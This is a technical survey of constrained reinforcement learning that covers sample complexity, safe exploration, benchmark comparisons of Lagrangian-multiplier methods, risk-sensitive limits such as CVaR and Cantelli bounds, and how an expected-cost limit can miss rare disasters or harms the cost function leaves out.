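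Tightening the limit is the standard way to get a strictly feasible policy. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, tighten it while training on samples from a simulator, so that the averaged final policy does not violate the original limit. The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^5$ in the best earlier result. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to several limits at once, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which a single policy can meet every limit. For long-run average reward, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by $\varepsilon\zeta/32$, and the number of samples again depends on $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

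An agent without a simulator can sample a state only by reaching it through its own actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that this need not make learning harder. For episodes of $H$ steps, its algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for relaxed feasibility, which matches the lower bound without constraints, and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility, where $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ refer to totals per episode. The relaxed result is for a mixture of all the policies used in training, so it does not guarantee that the last policy is safe to deploy. Even if the final policy is strictly feasible, the agent may have exceeded the limit while collecting samples.

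### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee that its first action is safe. If the delivery robot doesn't know which of its two routes crosses the yard, it may start by crossing it. With some prior knowledge, it can explore safely. If it knows that the slow route has no cost and that no trip can have a cost above 1, it can take the unknown route with probability 0.25 and keep its expected cost at or below 0.25. If the data then show that the unknown route has an expected cost of at most 0.5 per trip, the robot can raise the probability to 0.5 within the same bound.

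Algorithms for safe exploration generalise this procedure. They start with a policy known to be safe and allow another policy once the data rule out the models in which it would break the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for continuous states and actions. The algorithm represents its uncertainty about the environment with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible functions along with a best guess. It draws several possible environments from this model and looks for a policy that meets a tightened limit in all of them. A further constraint makes the agent collect enough information on each run, so it explores only when the most rewarding policy would yield too little.

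Under certain assumptions, an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in finitely many episodes while, with high probability, every policy it uses along the way meets the expected-cost limit. The main assumptions are that the agent starts with a model whose error has a known bound, and that at least one policy meets the limit with a margin in every environment within that bound. The initial model can come from a simulator or from old data. If the designer underestimates the model's error, the guarantee no longer applies.

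The proof also requires enough sampled environments that at least one is close to the real one. If each sample had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close, about 3,000 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one is. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can require many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. For larger problems, they replace the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks. They also tested the method on real robots.

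Earlier algorithms of this kind handled uncertainty differently. According to Vignola and colleagues, ActSafe (2025) explores first and then commits to a policy, so it may earn little reward early on. A 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues gives the agent a bonus for exploring and has a bound on the total reward lost during learning, but in practice such bonuses are sensitive to their settings. Vignola and colleagues criticise both approaches for tightening the limits more than necessary.

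An agent that learns from old records causes no new violations during training, because it doesn't act. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for this setting whose data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, and that the records cover what the target policy would do. A log of only slow trips, however long, contains no information about the fast route. If 1% of the logged trips are fast and the best policy takes the fast route on 25% of trips, the log has 1/25 as many fast trips as an equally long log from the best policy.

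## How closely do trained agents keep to their cost limits?

In simulated tests, the best current methods usually finish training with an average cost at or slightly below the limit. They often exceed the limit during training, in a third or more of episodes on navigation tasks. Even a trained policy with a low average cost can exceed the limit in a quarter of its episodes.

### The standard tests

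Most published results come from simulated robot tasks in Safety Gym (Ray and colleagues, 2019) and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023). Each task combines a robot with a goal and some hazards. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple wheeled car, a more agile racecar and a many-legged "ant". In the Goal task, the robot must reach a marked area without entering danger zones. In Button, it must press the right button and avoid the wrong ones, and in Push, it must move a box to a target. In Circle, it earns reward for moving around a circle. Names such as CarPush and RacecarGoal combine robot and task. Safety-Gymnasium also has velocity tasks, in which simulated animals and walkers earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for going too fast.

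An unsafe step typically has a cost of 1, and the usual limit is a total cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Papers report the return (the total reward per episode), the cost of the final policy and the cost during training.

Ray and colleagues compared unconstrained training, Lagrangian methods and trust-region methods in 2019. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) cites that comparison as evidence that simple Lagrangian methods can match or beat more complex trust-region methods. Its own results on the navigation tasks also suggest this.

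### A comparison from 2026

Belouadah and colleagues propose an update that reacts to a violation at once, before the multiplier has had time to rise. Let $g$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To a first approximation, the shortest parameter change that removes the excess has length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. An excess of 10 requires a step of length 2 if the gradient has length 5, but only 0.2 if it has length 50. Their method, CSPO, therefore uses the effective multiplier

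$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess to remove. The extra term is zero for every policy within the limit, so it leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged.

The agents trained on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps each, with five seeds (separate training runs with different random numbers). An agent counts as safe if its average cost over the last 100 of 500 training rounds is at most 25. The table gives return and cost for the four navigation tasks, where "Point" is another simple robot.

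| Task | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier | CPO (trust region) | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.70 / 26.8 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.05 / 24.1 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 23.79 / 23.7 |

CSPO met the limit on all four tasks and had the highest return among the methods that did. CPO exceeded the limit on three. The PID agents stayed close to the limit on three tasks but had very low returns. They did much better on HalfCheetah, a velocity task, with a return of 2,798 at a cost of 24.2, compared with CSPO's return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5.

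Any cost above 25 counts as a violation, however small the excess. On CarGoal, the plain multiplier earned more reward than CSPO but failed because its cost was 26.8, with a 95% interval of about ±2.0 that includes 25. CPO exceeded the limit by much more on CarButton, where its cost was 33.3.

Part of CSPO's lead may also come from tuning. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for velocity tasks, but kept one step size for the plain multiplier throughout. They also tried a rule that sets $\alpha$ automatically from the size of the violation. It controlled cost about as well as a well-chosen fixed value, but did not consistently get higher rewards.

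### Average cost or number of violations?

Counting violations during training ranks the methods differently. On PointButton, CSPO produced the better final policy but exceeded the limit in 104 rounds on average, compared with 83 for the plain multiplier. Its violations were shorter, lasting 3.7 rounds each compared with 5.1. Someone who cares about total exposure to unsafe policies would prefer the plain multiplier on this task.

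Zhang and colleagues measure safety by the share of training episodes with a total cost above 25. This is a stricter test than an average over a round, because low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. They adjust the multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering. ADRC treats all unpredictable influences on the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and sets the multiplier to cancel it.

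The target also moves, starting at the agent's current cost and falling smoothly to 25 so that the multiplier doesn't overreact early in training. If the cost starts at 100 with no trend and the speed parameter is 0.1, the target is about 80 after 10 units of time and 28 after 50.

The main experiments cover 12 robot-task combinations and four reinforcement learning algorithms, with five seeds each. The results on RacecarGoal with PPO, a widely used algorithm, were as follows.

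| Multiplier update | Training episodes over the limit | Average training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81% | 54.2 |
| PID | 72% | 49.0 |
| ADRC | 47% | 30.1 |

This is a large improvement, but the ADRC agents still exceeded the limit on average over training. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a spread of about 20 percentage points around each violation rate. On CarButton, the choice of update hardly mattered for DDPG and TD3, the two algorithms that learn from stored experience. At least 98.9% of their episodes were over the limit under all three updates.

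The violation rate has its own drawback as a measure for CMDPs. The best policy often uses its whole allowance, so its average cost is 25. If episode costs are spread evenly around that average, about half of them exceed 25. A method can therefore improve its violation rate by leaving part of the allowance unused, which may reduce its reward.

This happened during training on the velocity task Hopper, where Zhang and colleagues combined the updates with TRPO, a trust-region algorithm. The PID agents had an average cost of 24.4, exceeded the limit of 25 in 39% of episodes and earned a reward of 1,448. The ADRC agents had an average cost of 12.0, exceeded the limit in 1% of episodes and earned 1,081. PID agents trained with a limit of 12 might also have had few episodes above 25. ADRC's advantage is clearer in the final policies, where it had a higher reward (1,384 compared with 1,038) and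 a lower cost.

A low average cost doesn't guarantee few violations either. With PPO on the same task, the final ADRC policy had an average cost of 8.2, about a third of the limit of 25, but 24.6% of its episodes exceeded that limit. Those episodes account for at least 6.2 of the 8.2, so most of the others must have had costs near zero.

Results during training can also be poor predictors of how the final policy behaves. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on HalfCheetah with three seeds. They included PDO and RCPO, two older methods that use plain Lagrange multipliers, and CUP, which improves the policy's reward and then projects the policy back towards the cost limit.

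| Method | Training episodes over the limit | Average training cost | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDO | 32% | 22.2 | 5.8 | 2,469 |
| RCPO | 18% | 15.8 | 15.0 | 2,297 |
| RCPO with ADRC | 0% | 8.4 | 10.2 | 1,642 |
| CUP | 23% | 16.3 | 28.6 | 2,176 |

PDO had the most violations during training but the best final policy on both cost and reward. RCPO with ADRC had no violations during training but the lowest final reward. CUP's average cost was well within the limit during training but above it afterwards. These results favor PDO for an engineer who trains in a simulator and deploys only the result, and RCPO with ADRC for one who must train on a physical machine. The preferences are weak because there were only three seeds, and PDO's final cost varied between them by more than its average.

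Another common measure is the average size of violations, which depends on which episodes are averaged. Zhang and colleagues define it as the average excess over the limit among violating episodes. For TRPO with a plain multiplier on RacecarGoal, they report violations in 87.3% of episodes, an average size of 37.4 and an average cost of 61.5, against a limit of 25. These figures don't fit the definition. The average cost is 36.5 above the limit, so the excess averaged over all episodes must be at least 36.5, but 87.3% of 37.4 is only 32.7. The reported size must therefore be an average over all episodes, including those with no violation, which makes rare but serious violations look small.

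### What the violations look like

Zhang and colleagues also describe how three trained agents behave on a task in which a car earns the most reward by driving fast along a circle of radius 1.5. Two walls, each 1.125 from the centre, cut across the circle's left and right edges. Every step outside the circle or beyond a wall adds 1 to the cost, so the car can't follow the whole circle without incurring cost.

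They trained one agent with each multiplier update for 4,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, then ran each final policy once for 5,000 steps.

| Multiplier update | Unsafe steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 496 | Avoided the walls by driving an ellipse that left the circle |
| PID | 320 | Kept to the circle but often crossed the walls |
| ADRC | 132 | Kept to the circle with far fewer violations |

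The limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to 125 over this longer run, so all three agents exceeded it, the ADRC agent only slightly. One run per agent is weak evidence about expected cost, but these runs show where costs occurred, which the usual totals leave out. The plain agent incurred its cost mostly outside the circle, and the PID agent mostly at the walls.

### Sensitivity to settings

Published rankings also depend on how well the researchers tuned each method. Zhang and colleagues varied one setting of the PID update, the derivative gain $K_D$, which controls how strongly the multiplier reacts to rising cost. With PPO on CarPush, the results were:

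| $K_D$ | Training episodes over the limit | Average training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 35.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 46.8 |
| 0.01 | 67.3% | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 121.5 |

The table doesn't include the spread or number of seeds. In the main experiments, the violation rate of PID agents on this task varied between seeds by about 11 percentage points, so the jump to 99.8% is probably real, but the order of the middle two values could be chance. $K_D=1$ gives the fewest violations and $K_D=0.01$ the lowest average cost. The main experiments used $K_D=0.01$, so a PID baseline with $K_D=1$ might have come closer to ADRC, which exceeded the limit in 42% of episodes.

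ADRC is also sensitive to its settings, although Zhang and colleagues present it as robust. Its proportional gain sets how strongly the multiplier reacts to the gap between cost and target. On CarPush with PPO, a gain of 1 gave violations in 86% of episodes, worse than both the plain update (46%) and PID (67%) in the same test. A gain of 0.1 gave 16%, but the main experiments, which list the same gains, averaged 42% over five seeds, so a single good result is weak evidence for a setting.

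The multiplier's starting value and step size also matter. Belouadah and colleagues varied both for CSPO and the plain update, and found the plain update more sensitive. CSPO reached similar results for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but a value of 0.1 lowered its return.

These results help explain why researchers disagree about PID control. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that it often does no better in practice than the plain update. It usually did somewhat better in the ADRC experiments, but it earned far less reward on the navigation tasks in the CSPO comparison. Each finding can be correct for the settings and tasks that the team used.

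### Smoother multipliers and stored experience

Another approach is to recompute the multiplier from scratch after each batch of runs instead of adjusting the old one. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the policy is held fixed, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero when the cost is below the limit to as large as possible when it is above. Their method, SDLA, avoids this jump by making the multiplier respond smoothly to two averages of cost: the ordinary average $c$, and an average $m$ that gives more weight to runs whose reward is high after subtracting the cost penalty.

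The multiplier becomes positive when $c$ plus the value of $m$ at zero penalty exceeds the limit $d$. If every run has the same cost, the two averages are equal and the penalty starts at half the limit, well before any violation. Once policy and multiplier have settled at an intermediate value of $\lambda$, they satisfy

$$c+m=d+\lambda/\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the multiplier responds.

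In the delivery robot example, $\beta$ determines how close the cost comes to the limit. The robot mixes the two routes only when its multiplier is 6, and over long runs $c$ and $m$ are nearly equal, so $2c=0.25+6/\beta$. With $\beta=24$ the cost is exactly 0.25. With $\beta=12$ it is 0.375, which breaks the limit, and with $\beta=48$ it is about 0.19, which leaves part of the allowance unused. Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable $\beta$ gives the exact optimum under certain conditions, but calculating that $\beta$ requires the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

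In the HASARD benchmark, the agent sees only first-person colour images, which is more demanding than controlling a wheeled robot that receives a list of distances to nearby hazards. The PPO-based version of SDLA earned a higher average reward than the human baseline while keeping its average cost within the limit in 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty. The limit was 5 or 50, depending on the task. In four of those six combinations, SDLA's average cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

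Algorithms that learn from stored experience need fewer new runs because they reuse data from earlier policies, but their multipliers are harder to stabilise. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that, in addition to the usual oscillation, estimates of future reward may be unreliable within the cost limit because much of the stored data comes from policies that exceed it.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to keep guiding the policy towards safer actions during training. For each stored state, the algorithm samples several small changes to the policy's action, looks for one that lowers the predicted excess cost while staying close to the original action, and trains the policy towards it. The guidance stops if the original action already appears safe or no sampled change is good enough. On several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they found fewer violations and smaller swings in cost, with similar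 or higher reward.

The agent is trained toward the safer action but still takes its own action in the environment, so it can violate the limit while it learns. The guidance also relies on learned predictions of cost. In states where these are too low, the algorithm treats unsafe actions as safe. Liu and colleagues subtract an estimate of the average prediction error, but one correction for a whole batch can't remove errors that differ from state to state.

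### What simulated tests cannot show

A safety score counts only the events listed in the simulator's cost function. In the Push task, hitting a pillar has no cost, so a policy that does so can still get a perfect score. The simulator also detects every listed event, while a physical robot's sensors would miss some collisions.

The number of test episodes limits what a test without violations can show. If a fixed policy has no violations in 1,000 independent episodes, its true violation rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. For a robot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day, that is up to three violations a day. The number of training runs limits claims about the training method in the same way. If all five runs produce a policy within the cost limit, the method could fail in up to 45% of future runs at the same confidence level.

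Small changes to the environment can also make agents exceed their cost limits more often. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added noise to Swimmer, a velocity task, and measured the final policies trained with TRPO and ADRC. At the lowest noise level, the average cost barely changed, from 18.4 to 18.0, but the share of episodes over the limit rose from 12% to 28% and the reward fell by half. They leave tests on real robots and safety-critical systems to future work.

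## What harm can a policy do while its expected cost stays within the limit?

A policy can meet its expected-cost limit and still do great harm. It can concentrate its cost in a few terrible episodes, or cause harm that the cost function doesn't count. Stricter limits help with concentrated costs, but they reduce reward or require more data or computation. They don't help with uncounted harm, because they use the same cost function.

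### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose the limit is an expected total cost of 25 per episode. Policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,500 in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet the limit. If a cost of 25 represents a few scratched parcels and 2,500 represents a serious injury, few people would consider the two policies equally safe.

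Policies A and B differ in conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. A's CVaR is 25, since each of those episodes costs 25. B's is 500, because a fifth of its worst episodes cost 2,500 and the rest cost nothing.

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. If costs are never negative, episodes with a cost of at least $k$ contribute at least $k\,\mathbb{P}(C\ge k)$ to the expected cost. An expected cost of at most $d$ therefore implies

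$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge k)\le \frac{d}{k}.$$

This is Markov's inequality, and it is the only guarantee the limit gives about bad episodes. With $d=25$ and $k=2{,}500$, it allows a probability of at most 1%, which is exactly what B has. The expected cost alone gives no better bound, because for any $k$ above 25 a policy could have a cost of $k$ with probability $25/k$ and no cost otherwise.

Trained agents can come fairly close to this worst case. The final ADRC policy on Hopper had an average cost of 8.2, so by Markov's inequality at most about 33% of episodes could exceed a cost of 25, and 24.6% did.

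An indicator cost, which is either 0 or 1 at each step, caps the cost of a 1,000-step episode at 1,000. But under an expected cost limit of 25, a policy could still be unsafe at every step in 2.5% of its episodes if it is safe in the rest. An indicator also gives a scratch and a fatal collision the same cost.

### Limits on the worst episodes

A chance constraint requires $\mathbb{P}(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$, where $\ell$ is now a limit on the cost of a single episode and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of episodes that may exceed it. In finance, the smallest $\ell$ that satisfies this constraint is called the value at risk.

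A CVaR limit requires the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes to be at most $\ell$. Algorithms usually calculate CVaR as

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_\eta\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

For policy B with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the minimum is at $\eta=0$ and equals $20\times 25=500$, as before.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses a third kind of limit, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that $C$ exceeds its mean by $t>0$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting $t=\ell-\mu$ and requiring this bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

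$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\ \le\ \ell.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean cost must lie at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. If episode costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 standard deviations would be enough.

Policy A meets each of these limits at $\ell=25$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the smallest limit policy B can meet depends strongly on the type of limit.

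| Type of limit | Smallest limit that B meets |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0 |
| Expected cost | 25 |
| CVaR | 500 |
| Cantelli | about 1,109 |

The chance constraint is the weakest of the four here, weaker even than the expected-cost limit. B passes because 99% of its episodes have no cost, and it would still pass if each bad episode had a cost of a million. A chance constraint suits harms with a clear threshold, such as a battery running out, but not harms that can always get worse.

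A CVaR limit also restricts how bad the worst episodes can be. For any $k$ above $\ell$, episodes costing at least $k$ contribute at least $k\,\mathbb{P}(C\ge k)/\varepsilon$ to the average cost over the worst share $\varepsilon$. The limit keeps that average at or below $\ell$, so the probability of such episodes is at most $\varepsilon\ell/k$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\ell=25$, episodes costing 2,500 or more can occur at most 0.05% of the time, compared with 1% under an expected-cost limit of 25.

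Every policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint. The reverse is false, so a designer who wants only a chance constraint rules out some acceptable policies by using either stricter limit.

### Why rare violations are hard to learn from

That loss is worth accepting because an algorithm must estimate the constraint from data. Suppose a policy violates its limit in 2% of episodes and the algorithm collects 100 episodes per update. Then 13% of updates will contain no violations, and the algorithm will learn nothing from them about which actions to avoid.

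The Cantelli paper compares estimators by their relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the quantity itself. With $N$ episodes, it grows in proportion to

- $1/(pN)$ when the algorithm counts violations, where $p$ is their probability;
- $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for CVaR, because only the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes carries information;
- $1/(fN)$ for the Cantelli limit, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost.

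If most episodes have some cost, as with battery use, the Cantelli estimate stays stable however small $\varepsilon$ is. If only 1 episode in 1,000 has any cost, $f$ is tiny too and the advantage disappears. Rare accidents in an otherwise harmless task are therefore the hardest case for all three.

The Cantelli limit depends on the variance, and so on the square of the episode cost, but learning algorithms need costs that arise step by step. If $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$, then without discounting

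$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

For an episode with costs of 3 and then 4, the terms are 9 and $16+24$, which add up to $49=7^2$. Each step's term depends on the cost accumulated before it, so the state must include the running total.

### How well the Cantelli limit worked

The paper extends CPO, the trust-region method, to the Cantelli limit and calls the result Canary. The experiments required that at most 2% of episodes exceed the cost limit. In EcoAnt, a legged robot runs on a limited battery, and the cost limit was 150. PointGoal, a version of the Safety-Gymnasium task, had a limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a $4\times4$ grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile, with a limit of 5.5.

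Each cell gives the violation rate, the share of 30 training runs whose violation rate was at most 2%, and the reward, all measured in the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary (Cantelli limit) | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO (CVaR limit) | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO (CVaR limit) | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
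| CPO (counts violations) | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| PPO (no limit) | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but 8 of its 90 runs still exceeded 2%. It also gave up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt, CPO earned two and a half times as much with a violation rate of 3.0%, and an engineer who could accept 3% might prefer it. CPO with a target of 1% might have met the 2% requirement and still earned more than Canary, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was as reliable as Canary and earned more on average, though the difference is within the margin of error.

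On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run ended with a policy that broke the Cantelli limit. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the cost limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, rather than the required 7. The policies still usually met the 2% requirement because Cantelli's inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred. In a separate test on IcyLake, violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of whatever threshold the researchers set.

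Assuming a normal distribution would have greatly underestimated the violation rates. For the mean 6.1 standard deviations below the limit, it predicts a rate of around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about 2 million times higher. For the mean 5.0 standard deviations below, it predicts around one in ten million, and the actual rate was about 30,000 times higher.

### Limits at every step

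All of these limits apply to the total cost of an episode, so a policy can satisfy them and still take a single dangerous step. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an expected total averages the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. A car must keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, because it can still collide even if its average distance is large.

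The strictest response is to require that the agent never enters an unsafe state. A CMDP can express this with an indicator cost for unsafe states and a limit of 0, because a non-negative cost with an expected value of 0 is 0 with probability 1. But Slater's condition then fails, so the optimal multipliers may have no upper bound.

In their work on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues give each state its own multiplier. They argue that a single multiplier penalises the agent equally everywhere, which in practice makes the agent too cautious in safe regions and not cautious enough near hazards. With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network estimates them. Raising the network's output near a hazard also tends to raise it in safe places nearby, and as the policy changes, the network's estimates can get worse for hazards that the agent no longer visits.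 Both effects add to the usual oscillation.

To stabilise training, the method adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which responds immediately. It also trains the network towards a target value for each state instead of adjusting its parameters in the direction of the violation. The formulation assumes that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. If a gust of wind can push a drone into a wall whatever the drone does, no policy satisfies a limit of zero.

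Lin and colleagues handle that kind of randomness by maximising how long the agent survives. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying in the safe states for $n$ steps eventually shrinks like $\Lambda^n$ for some number $\Lambda\le1$. They split control into an emergency part and a regular part. The emergency part maximises $\Lambda$ against the worst regular action, and the regular part minimises running costs given that the system stays safe.

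A per-step survival rate close to 1 may still be too low over a long run. With $\Lambda=0.999$, the agent has roughly a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Lin and colleagues assume that some emergency policy meets the safety requirement. The emergency policy also ignores running costs, so the system may give up a lot of performance for a tiny gain in survival.

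### Limits on every run

A designer who can tolerate some cost, but not an overrun, can require the total to stay within the allowance in every run. The agent then needs to know how much it has left. Sauté RL and similar methods add the remaining allowance $z_t$ to the state. It starts at $\ell$ and falls by the cost of each step, so that without discounting

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t.$$

The agent must keep $z_t$ at or above 0. Because $z_t$ is part of the state, the requirement no longer depends on the history, and the designer can enforce it with a large penalty for letting $z_t$ fall below 0.

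Crossing the yard on every fourth trip earns the delivery robot as much reward as the best policy under the expected-cost limit, and the only extra requirement is memory to count trips.

Enforcing the limit in every run sacrifices more reward when costs are random. Suppose the robot makes ten trips with a total cost limit of 1, and each crossing has a 10% chance of an accident with cost 1. Crossing earns 10 and going around earns 4. If the limit applies to expected cost, the robot can cross on every trip, because ten crossings have an expected cost of 1. It earns 100, but has more than one accident in 26% of runs. If the limit must hold in every run, the robot has to stop crossing after its first accident. On average, it crosses 6.5 times in the ten trips and earns about 79.

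This robot can respond to the outcomes of earlier crossings, so it still earns much more than the 40 it would get from never crossing. If one crossing could cost more than the remaining allowance, the robot could not cross at all. McMahan and Zhu showed that finding the best policy under such limits is also NP-hard in general.

### Allowance borrowed from other futures

An expected-cost limit can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, even when no rare disaster is involved. Haviv gave the standard counterexample in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse it in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

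The system starts in state $x$ and moves with equal probability to chain 1 or to state $y$. A chain is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. The agent chooses only at $y$, where action $a$ leads to chain 2 and action $b$ leads to chain 3.

| Chain | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 (action $a$) | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 (action $b$) | 20 | 0.1 |

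The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 0.125. Starting from $x$, action $a$ gives an expected share of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.05=0.125$, exactly the limit, and action $b$ gives 0.15. Choosing $b$ even occasionally would exceed the limit, so always choosing $a$ is the only feasible policy and therefore optimal.

If the system starts at $y$, action $b$ has a share of 0.1, which is within the limit, and earns twice as much as $a$. So the agent's best choice at $y$ is $b$ if the system starts there but $a$ if it starts at $x$, even though the choice has the same consequences in both cases. The rest of the best policy from $x$ is therefore not optimal from $y$, which violates Bellman's principle.

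The cause is that both branches share one allowance. Chain 1 is over the limit by 0.075 and occurs half the time, so the other half has to stay under the limit by 0.075. The agent at $y$ therefore has an effective limit of 0.05:

$$\frac{0.125-0.5\times0.2}{0.5}=0.05.$$

By the time the agent reaches $y$, it knows that chain 1 will not happen, but it still has to act more cautiously to make up for what would have happened there.

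Borrowing also works in the opposite direction, and then it looks worse. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person has a small chance of winning the lottery and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. Without a win, they can avoid buying a yacht and be broke 20% of the time. With a 1% chance of winning, the unused allowance from the losing branch gives the winner an effective limit of

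$$\frac{0.3-0.99\times0.2}{0.01}=10.2.$$

A share of time can't exceed 1, so this is no limit at all. The winner may squander everything because winning was unlikely.

An agent that replans during a run can therefore break its own limit. If it reaches $y$ and solves the CMDP again with the original limit of 0.125, it chooses $b$, and the expected share from the start rises to 0.15. It should instead carry forward the effective limit of 0.05. Chong and colleagues prove that, under the usual optimality conditions, this adjustment keeps the original policy optimal at every state it can reach. Alternatively, the agent can keep the same penalty per unit of cost throughout. In Haviv's example, any penalty of at least 200 makes $a$ at least as good as $b$ at $y$, wherever the system started.

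Sample-path constraints require each run to meet the limit on its own, with probability 1. Runs within the limit can't offset runs that exceed it, so a policy is feasible at the start exactly when it is feasible at every state it can reach. But in Haviv's example, this leaves no feasible policy, because half of all runs end up in chain 1, where the share is 0.2, above the limit. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions affect, here chains 2 and 3. The agent then chooses $b$ from either starting point.

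That suggestion is sensible for an individual decision, but it lets the overall share rise to 0.15. Haviv's optimal policy is right if the limit describes the total damage from a large fleet, because it then makes sense for some vehicles to compensate for others. But if the limit protects a particular person who is present in only one branch, less harm in the other branches does not help that person.

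*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that expected-cost and sample-path limits are equivalent for certain classes of MDP, but give different feasible and optimal policies in many others. The delivery robot meets both limits if it picks a new route at random before every trip, but only the expected-cost limit if it picks one route at random for the whole run. For systems that can get stuck in one of several separate sets of states, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* shows that if any policy meets the sample-path limit, some nearly optimal policy chooses actions based only on the current state.

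However, these sample-path constraints apply to long-run averages, so they don't prevent a single disaster. One crash in an endless run adds nothing to the average cost per step. Limits on total cost that track how much of the allowance remains are better suited to preventing such harm.

### Harm that the cost function leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot has a third route through a school playground. The route earns 11, and the designer forgot to give it a cost. The robot will take it on every trip. The policy's expected cost and CVaR are both 0, and the robot never uses any of its allowance, so the policy satisfies each of the stricter limits.

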